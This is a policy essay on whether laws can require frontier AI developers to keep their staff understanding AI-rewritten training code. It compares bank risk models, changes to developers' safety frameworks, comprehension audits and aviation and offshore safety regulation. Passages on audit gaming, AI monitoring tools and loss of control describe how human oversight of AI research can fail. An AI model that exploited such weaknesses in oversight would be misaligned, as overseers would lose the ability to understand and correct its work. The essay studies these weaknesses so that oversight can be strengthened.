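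Suppose teams without a target find 60% of the planted faults, and the legislature hopes that a target will raise this to 80%. The trial would need about 80 exercises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Five developers could supply these if each put 16 teams in each group. The trial would need somewhat more exercises in practice, because teams at one company share habits and colleagues, and those with a target might teach the others. The examiners would have to choose the faults, since developers could pick ones their teams were sure to find. If the teams with targets found no more faults than the rest, the legislature could change the targets before applying them to everyone.

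## Whether firms that set their own measures set them low

A developer that picks the faults its engineers must find also decides how hard the test is. Planning laws usually gave firms less freedom than that. A factory could set its own goal for toxic releases, but it reported the releases in pounds, like every other factory. Banks have had more freedom. Since 2007, many European banks have used their own estimates of how risky their loans are to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. This is the closest precedent for a developer that measures its own staff's understanding.

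### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders often want the bank to hold less of it, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. Under the older rules, a bank that lent €100 million to companies generally needed €8 million of capital, however likely the companies were to repay. In 2004 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, offered an alternative. A bank could build a statistical model to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. If the supervisor approved the model, a formula turned the estimates into a capital requirement.

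The table applies that formula to €100 million of loans to large companies, assuming that the bank loses 45% of any loan that defaults and that the loans have two and a half years to run.

| Estimated probability of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | €2.4m |
| 0.5% | €5.6m |
| 1.0% | €7.4m |
| 1.5% | €8.4m |
| 2.0% | €9.2m |

Suppose the true probability of default is 2% and the bank's model estimates it at 1%. The bank then holds €7.4 million in capital instead of €9.2 million. If the loans earn €1 million a year, the shareholders' return rises from about 11% to 13.5%. The bank's analysts can get this result without lying, because they choose which years of data to use and how to group borrowers, and they can defend each choice on technical grounds to a supervisor who knows the borrowers less well.

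Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, checked banks' own risk estimates against what happened to individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved to model-based regulation at different times, so the researchers could compare loans under approved models with loans under the older rules. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

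The 2014 working-paper version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than other loans, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. Based on the table above, a bank that estimated a default rate of 1% when the actual rate was between 1.5% and 2% would hold an eighth to a fifth less capital than it should.

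Germany introduced the system just before the financial crisis, so some of the low estimates may have been honest errors. But such errors should not be larger at the banks that profit more from them. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the models, which suggests their loan officers knew these borrowers were riskier than the estimates implied.

Supervisors had approved these models. Braithwaite relied on such approval to keep out weak rules, but here it did not prevent a fairly large bias, even though bank supervisors have far more staff and legal power than any AI regulator. The bias was detectable only because borrowers eventually defaulted or repaid. There may never be a similar way to check an AI developer's estimate of its engineers' understanding.

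### How bank regulators responded

Regulators first examined the models more closely. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings. Correcting them added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is about €22 billion more capital.

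The Basel Committee also agreed in 2017 on an output floor, which prevents a bank from using its own models to bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard percentages would give. The European Union began applying the floor at 50% in 2025 and will reach the full level in 2030. The Committee also set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates. For loans to large companies and other banks, a bank may still estimate the probability of default, but no longer how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

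In the example, the standard requirement is €8 million, so the full floor would be €5.8 million if these were the bank's only loans. The floor limits only extreme underestimates. A bank that estimated a default rate of 0.1% would have to hold €5.8 million instead of €2.4 million, but a bank that estimated 1% when the true rate was 2% would still hold €7.4 million, because that is above the floor.

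In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argued that making regulation even more complex was unlikely to make banks more stable, and that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. But a crude rule treats safe and risky borrowers alike, which is why regulators allowed models in the first place.

A legislature could build something like an output floor into understanding targets. Every developer would have to take one simple test, however crude, alongside whatever measure it preferred. Suppose the common test is to find faults that outside examiners plant in the code, and a developer's teams find half of them but pass 90% of the developer's own oral examinations. If the law credited a developer with at most 20 points more than its result on the common test, this one would score 70%. The developer would keep its own measure but gain less by making it easy.

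### What developers have changed in their frameworks

Frontier developers have chosen their own measures of dangerous capability since 2023, so their frameworks offer more direct evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all rewritten theirs. The table lists some of the main changes, with the companies' words in quotation marks.

| Date | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
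| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full capability tests at least every three months | At least every six months |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | A framework described as "exploratory" | Recommended security levels for each threshold, but adoption "may depend on" other developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | Models at "High" need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
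| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is one of four tracked risks | The framework no longer tracks persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard covers theft of model weights by employees | Standard excludes employees with access to systems that process the weights |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for "harmful manipulation" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind | No such promise |
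| April 2026 | Meta | Covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Also covers loss of control |

Some of these changes clearly made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. This extension matters more for human understanding than anything else in the table. Meta added loss of control, a risk that the first version of its framework had left out.

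Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's "medium" looked like a firm limit, but the company scored its own models. Outsiders can check even less under the later wording, because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed work, which is believable because a hurried test can miss abilities that a careful one would find.

The change to Anthropic's security standard is more troubling because of its timing. It may well be unreasonable to expect a company to stop a thief who already works on the systems that handle the weights. But the narrower promise took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

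OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made opposite decisions about nearly the same risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, preferring to address it through its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could read the same research, so something besides the research must have contributed to the difference. If a law let developers choose how to measure understanding, they would probably disagree in similar ways about what counts as understanding.

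Like Google DeepMind's clause, provisions in OpenAI's and Meta's standards make the company's own requirements depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Meta reserved its most severe level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, this wording excludes a Meta model from that level if a competitor has already released one that is just as dangerous.

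### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known revision is Anthropic's. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The original wording in the table is quoted from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", as Firstpost reported.

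Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its pledge. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In its blog post, it added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument against pausing alone: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic argued that responsible developers would then fall behind and the world might end up less safe.

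Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. An Anthropic board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew bind him so that he can't steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A promise to pause similarly binds a company in advance. It is easy to keep until the company has a powerful model ready and a rival close behind, and Anthropic withdrew its promise under those conditions.

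The new version did add some duties, in sections on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company therefore promised more disclosure but less action on risks. It lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May, making four in about three months.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when version 3.0 appeared. The law lets developers amend their own frameworks, so a developer could remove a target for human understanding in the same way.

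*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Anthropic did carry out many of the tests and safeguards it had promised, so some people went too far in saying that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Its record is better evidence about promises that would have made it stop while others continued.

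In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a broader attack on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, added that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". The organisers published the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

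"Quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and defended publicly. It fits the May 2025 security change better. The statement also leaves out how other developers had changed their own frameworks. Its authors did have a reason to single out Anthropic, because they thought the company was using its reputation for safety to attract investors.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

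Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic moved in the other direction. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision.

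Anthropic raised its own standard, found that it fell short of the new standard, and delayed training its latest AI model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, where they fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

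Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, so the company's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum its own chief executive favors. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. A company could reasonably say it will accept the full wait once its rivals must do the same, and Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

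How much difference will these steps make? The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran them through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
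| 60- to 90-day wait on the same terms | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and the estimates for the longer wait have wide ranges. The estimates also measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Six weeks of security work could be very useful even if the delay barely changes when the next model appears.

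Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic were faking a pause it had announced so publicly. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss.

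Anthropic can also easily reverse the delay and the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes them into its framework, California probably cannot penalise the company for abandoning them, unless Anthropic misleads the public about what it is doing.

In September, Amodei compared METR's outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The German evidence makes the comparison even more worrying, since banks underestimated their risks even with those penalties in place.

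### Changing a standard because of rivals or because of evidence

Developers have mostly tightened their frameworks by adding reviews, reports and risks to track, and mostly loosened them by weakening promises that would have held back a model while competitors released theirs. The delay of November 2026 is an important exception, though Anthropic chose its timing and no earlier promise required it. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but four companies and a handful of changes are too few to establish a general rule.

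Competition can also push standards up. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it would help explain why frameworks spread so quickly after Anthropic published the first one. This pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and that do not slow a company down much. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers described the opposite pressure, which discourages any company from slowing down alone.

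Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause is hard to classify as a response to evidence, which would seem to justify the revision, or to competition, which would not. If its rivals really are less careful, their speed affects whether a pause would reduce the danger. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does.

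The problem is that every developer can claim the 80% for itself. If each believes it is the most careful, each will conclude that it should keep going, without having learned anything about whether its own model is safe. The argument supports a common rule much better than a weaker one that each developer sets for itself, and Amodei now asks for legislation.

A company that discovers its test can't reliably show whether a model has crossed a threshold could stop earlier, to leave a margin for error, or drop the threshold. The discovery alone doesn't favour dropping it. When a company does so and also cites competition, competition is probably the main reason.

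This suggests that developers would keep some parts of a target for human understanding more faithfully than others. They would probably keep a promise to publish the results of comprehension audits. But if they had promised to hold back a release until the responsible team could explain its code, they would be under pressure to break that promise the first time a team failed while a rival was about to launch. They might then justify the release by pointing to real faults in the examination, since any new examination will have some.

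As a partial remedy, the 2004 bank rules required a bank that wanted to switch to its own model to calculate its capital both ways for a period first, so that its supervisor could see the difference. A law could require the same when a developer replaces one measure of understanding with another. Suppose a developer wants to replace oral examinations, which 60% of its teams pass, with written summaries. Under such a law, it might have to use both for six months and publish the results. If 95% of the same teams passed on their summaries, the developer would have to explain the 35-point difference before claiming that its staff understood more.

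## Whether human understanding can be measured well enough to regulate

If 60% of a developer's teams pass oral examinations and 95% of the same teams pass on written summaries, a regulator has to decide which figure to rely on. That depends on whether the legislature wants to measure attention (whether anyone looked at the work), comprehension (whether they can explain it), or effective oversight (whether they would catch a fault in it).

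### Looking, explaining and catching faults

Suppose examiners study two teams at the same developer, each responsible for training code that AI agents rewrite every week. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that someone on the team read | 100% | 20% |
| Questions the team answered well in an oral examination | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Planted faults the team found within a day | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

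Team A reads every change and can explain how the code is supposed to work, but it misses most of the places where the code behaves differently. Team B reads one change in five, but it has a tool that runs the old and new code on the same inputs and flags any difference. It catches most of the faults, though it can only partly explain the code. In the invented case from Bodkin and colleagues, the team with the fine-tuning tool had reviewed every change, so it did well on attention, but it did badly on comprehension.

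The ten planted faults are an incomplete test, because the examiners chose them and Team B's tool can show only differences between two versions. If test questions had leaked into the training data before the rewrite, both versions would give the same misleading result, and somebody would have to understand the data to suspect a problem. Team B might also struggle to repair the faults it found. For this reason, Chan and colleagues seem right to define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it.

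Ten faults is also a small sample. A team that finds 60% of faults in the long run has about a one in six chance of finding at least eight out of ten.

### An experiment on learning with AI

The best evidence that AI can reduce comprehension comes from an experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program work on other tasks while it waits for one to finish. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

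The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI scored higher than about 77% of those who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which come closest to testing whether people can catch faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them on their own. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

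They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
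| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions. But the first and last rows suggest that finished work can be a poor guide to understanding. The AI wrote the code in both groups, so an inspector who looked at the files would have seen little difference between people who scored 39% and people who scored 86%.

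Time spent is also a poor measure of understanding. People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it in, but did no better on the quiz. Among people with the same access to AI, those who spent more time actively coding tended to score lower, because the experienced programmers worked faster. If a developer reported how many hours its engineers spent on AI-written code, the figure would reflect how much attention they gave it, and perhaps their inexperience, but not how well they understood it.

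The experiment has limits. It measured what people learned about one library in about an hour, while the worry at frontier developers is that experts will lose track of a system over months. The participants received a flat $150 and had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require less from people than a chat assistant does. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The gap appeared at every level of experience, so the result is not limited to beginners.

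The work that went into the quiz may matter as much to a regulator as the result. Shen and Tamkin tried five versions and ran four pilot studies with 186 people to get a reliable test of seven concepts. Nobody could do that for each new piece of training code, which might change before the test was ready. An oral examiner can adapt to new code at once, but only by asking questions that nobody has tested.

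In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that records of AI use cover many people but do not show what they can do without AI, while experiments show this only for small groups in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking the two by testing people who agree to share their records and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. A frontier developer would be a good place to try this, since it already has records of its employees' AI use.

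### What code reviews can show

Bodkin and colleagues' figures on falling review comments measure attention. They studied 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their monthly totals.

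| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter, because the changes got longer. Measured per change, AI-written changes received as many comments as the others. Neither measure is clearly better. A reviewer has more to check in 600 lines than in 366, but Bodkin and colleagues counted every line, including those in software-generated files that nobody needs to read.

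The review rate is even harder to interpret. A change counted as reviewed if one person other than its author submitted a formal review, which might have taken an hour or ten seconds. The comparison between the last two columns is also unclear because some popular AI tools leave no trace in the code they write, so some of the changes in the middle column were probably AI-written too.

A missing comment can mean that the reviewer did not look, that the code was clear, or that the reviewer and programmer discussed it elsewhere. The figures are still useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and in which projects with more review participation had fewer defects after release.

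The most worrying trend is among 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter, presumably with automated tools. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026. Much of that fall came from projects that joined the data later. In repositories that had been active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June.

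If a law had required people to review 70% of AI-written changes, these open-source projects would have met that target in June 2026, but nobody would have known whether any reviewer understood the code.

### How teams could game an examination

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to take a test unaided used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The cheating stopped after the researchers moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens. These participants had very little at stake. A team whose release depends on the result would be under much more pressure to cheat, although doing so in front of two auditors would be harder.

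Bodkin and colleagues expect teams to try cramming. Auditors can call the meeting at short notice, depart from their agenda, and ask follow-up questions like the one that exposed the gap in the fine-tuning case. They do not have to accept rehearsed answers as evidence of understanding.

Some rehearsal would be welcome, though. If engineers study every major change because an auditor might question them about it, the law is working. Bodkin and colleagues hope for this effect and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Rehearsal would be harmful if engineers just memorised good answers to last quarter's questions, so auditors would need to keep changing the questions.

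A developer could also try to steer auditors towards easy samples, so the auditors choose the work themselves. The team proposes who will attend, but the auditors check the list against the project's history. They can summon people who did important work and disregard a good speaker who had no part in it. A developer could still hide a whole project, though probably not a large one, because somebody has to approve the computing power.

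AI-written documents are a harder problem. Auditors look for decision records made at the time of the work and count missing ones against the team. A team can satisfy them by having an AI agent write a thoughtful design record for every change, even if nobody reads it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking how much people revise such documents and how they question their AI agents. But once staff know that auditors read their conversations with the agents, they can ask a few questions each time for show.

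Lin and colleagues call this decay "ritualization" and consider it a rational response to an organisation that rewards speed. They recommend using checks selectively, tying them to the particular task, and crediting employees for time spent reconstructing how something works. The last suggestion may be the most useful, because an engineer who loses a bonus by studying the code will find a way round almost any examination.

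### The proposed pilot

No developer has piloted the comprehension audit, so there is no evidence yet that it measures what it is meant to measure. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits at one frontier developer. Nothing would have to stop if a team failed. They would register the outcomes in advance, and the main criteria for success are:

- two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time on the grade for each topic and on whether there are minor gaps;
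- auditors finish preparing within the time allowed in 90% of cases;
- at least 90% of meetings take place on schedule.

They would also survey the participants. If the audits found enough gaps, they would check whether warning signs such as a drop in review comments had predicted those gaps.

The agreement criterion is weaker than it looks. Suppose 95% of topics earn a pass, and two auditors hand out grades at random in that proportion without listening to anyone. They will agree 0.95² + 0.05² of the time, or 90.5%, and meet the criterion. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

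*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, 90% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. The pilot should therefore report kappa as well, although 22 audits with few failures would give only a rough estimate.

Two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, this could mean either that the staff understand their work very well or that the audit cannot detect the problem. The developer could help separate these explanations by testing the auditors. It might present ten contributions with the people who did the work, and ten with colleagues who had spent one evening reading an AI-written summary. If the auditors could not tell the two groups apart, the audit would not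 be ready for use in law.

Even a successful pilot would not show how pressure affects the results, because staff have little reason to game an examination that cannot delay anything. A second trial in which failures delayed minor internal releases would be more informative.

### The case for regulating something else

People who would leave human understanding out of the law can argue that AI may be the better reviewer. Chan and colleagues note that automated oversight tools could be more effective than people, or cheaper. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no employee would accept. Chan and colleagues also compare AI with high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software that behaves roughly as they intend without working in machine code.

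Human reviewers improve on an AI reviewer only if they catch faults that it misses. Suppose some code contains 100 faults, of which the AI finds 90 and engineers would find 50. If the engineers are as likely to find the ten faults the AI missed as any others, they would find five of them, halving the number that remain. If they find only obvious faults that the AI has already found, their review adds delay and finds nothing new. Having both review the same code with planted faults would show which case is closer to the truth.

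Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that even groups trying to fully automate AI research admit that doing so safely is an unsolved problem. People also have to understand the monitoring system's code. The comparison with programming languages is only partly convincing, because a compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, while a request to an AI agent leaves a great deal open. Lin and colleagues add that better AI would not remove the danger, since people get less practice at handling failures when they are rare. These are good reasons for caution about relying on AI review. But they put the burden of proof on AI review, and an opponent could fairly ask for the same proof that comprehension audits prevent accidents.

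Another objection is that human review could slow safety work. Chan and colleagues warn that AI may speed up safety research less than other research, because progress on safety is harder to measure. A rule that made safety teams wait for human understanding to catch up might widen that gap. If a team failed an audit of a new monitoring tool, the developer might have to keep using an older one that misses more attacks.

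The pilot's 150 hours of staff time leaves out the time that engineers would spend studying in case the auditors chose them. If each member of the team of thirty studied for three hours a week, this would take about 4,500 hours a year. Some of that study would be worthwhile because it would prevent faults. A law could let a safeguard stay in use after a failed audit if pausing it would increase the risk. Auditors would have to make that decision, because a developer could describe almost anything as a safeguard.

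Limits on computing power or pace would be easier to check. Data centres keep records of their use, and anyone with access to the logs can count the days before a developer uses a new model for research. Bodkin and colleagues note that the AI Futures Project has proposed both a cap on computing power for research that makes models more capable and a compulsory wait before a model may be used for AI research. The Becker bill in California has similar provisions. Such limits would still need careful definitions, and a developer could comply with all of them while training a model on code that none of its staff could explain. Limits and requirements for human understanding address different dangers, and a legislature that doubts it can measure understanding could reasonably start with the limits.

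The most general objection applies to any precise threshold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of the leading developers. The researchers were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people are worried about. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". A third pointed out that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

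The group was not a random sample, since 182 people had received invitations, and the questions were not about targets for human understanding. Still, the first comment applies well to them. "Staff must understand the training code" addresses the real concern but is almost impossible to enforce. "Engineers must answer 80% of questions correctly" is enforceable, but a team could meet it and still be unable to notice a dangerous fault.

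An oral examination partly avoids this problem because the auditor can ask follow-up questions about any risk that an answer raises. It is less consistent, though, since two auditors may ask different questions and give different grades. Failing an audit also has milder consequences than crossing most red lines. It pauses one piece of work until the team can explain it, so a badly chosen standard would do less harm and be easier to correct.

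Many of the researchers who doubted red lines preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI has automated research. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured such measures, although only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The doubts were more about red lines than about the danger, since 17 of the 25 participants raised the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

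A law could follow their advice by requiring audits and publishing the results without setting a pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody can tell from numbers alone when to stop. A compromise would require a pause only for the plainest failures, such as when nobody on the responsible team can describe a critical component. Two auditors should find it much easier to agree on that than on whether a team's understanding is 75% or 80%.

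## Whether regulators can judge and enforce a developer's own target

A rule that pauses work after a plain failure needs an outside regulator who can find out about the failure and enforce the pause. Braithwaite's scheme depends on such a regulator, and his critics doubt that one can exist. Regulators of oil platforms and airliners have had to judge companies' own safety work, with very different results.

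### Oil platforms in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Scotland, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the inspections had been "superficial to the point of being of little use".

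Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for every platform, and the government made this a legal duty in 1992. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An offshore operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had to accept the case before the platform could operate, a job it now shares with an environmental regulator. Officials must also accept any material change in advance, and an operator that ignores its own accepted procedures commits an offence.

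This is very close to enforced self-regulation, and it reverses the burden of proof in SB 53. California must prove that a developer broke its framework, whereas an offshore operator cannot start work until it has persuaded officials. Buhl and colleagues describe the same presumption, that a system counts as unsafe until reviewers find the argument for its safety convincing. They add that an AI safety case would have to justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

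Suppose the developer that employs the team of thirty had to write a safety case before its next training run. It might argue that the team understands the rewritten code, and offer records showing that an engineer reviewed every change. An official could reject the case because an engineer can review a change without understanding it. The developer would then have to run oral examinations or planted-fault exercises before training began.

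An offshore platform can have an accepted safety case and still be poorly maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors examined maintenance on nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate. They found that maintenance varied widely, often within one company, and that senior managers made too little use of information about the condition of their equipment. No British platform has since had a disaster on Piper Alpha's scale, but such disasters are so rare that their absence proves little about whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do, although most practitioners think so.

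A safety case can be nearly worthless if nobody challenges it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the contractor had finished the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people who should have objected assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A team that has trained a dozen models without an accident could easily make the same assumption about its code.

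### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had the power to refuse approval, because no new airliner may carry passengers until the agency certifies its design. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down when one faulty sensor wrongly showed that it was too high. This flaw contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

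The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of its checking. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's programme. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA's oversight office knew too little about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

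Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. An early version could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speed, but some of the FAA officials involved still had the weaker version in mind.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

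The FAA knew much more after the first crash, in October 2018. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued emergency instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

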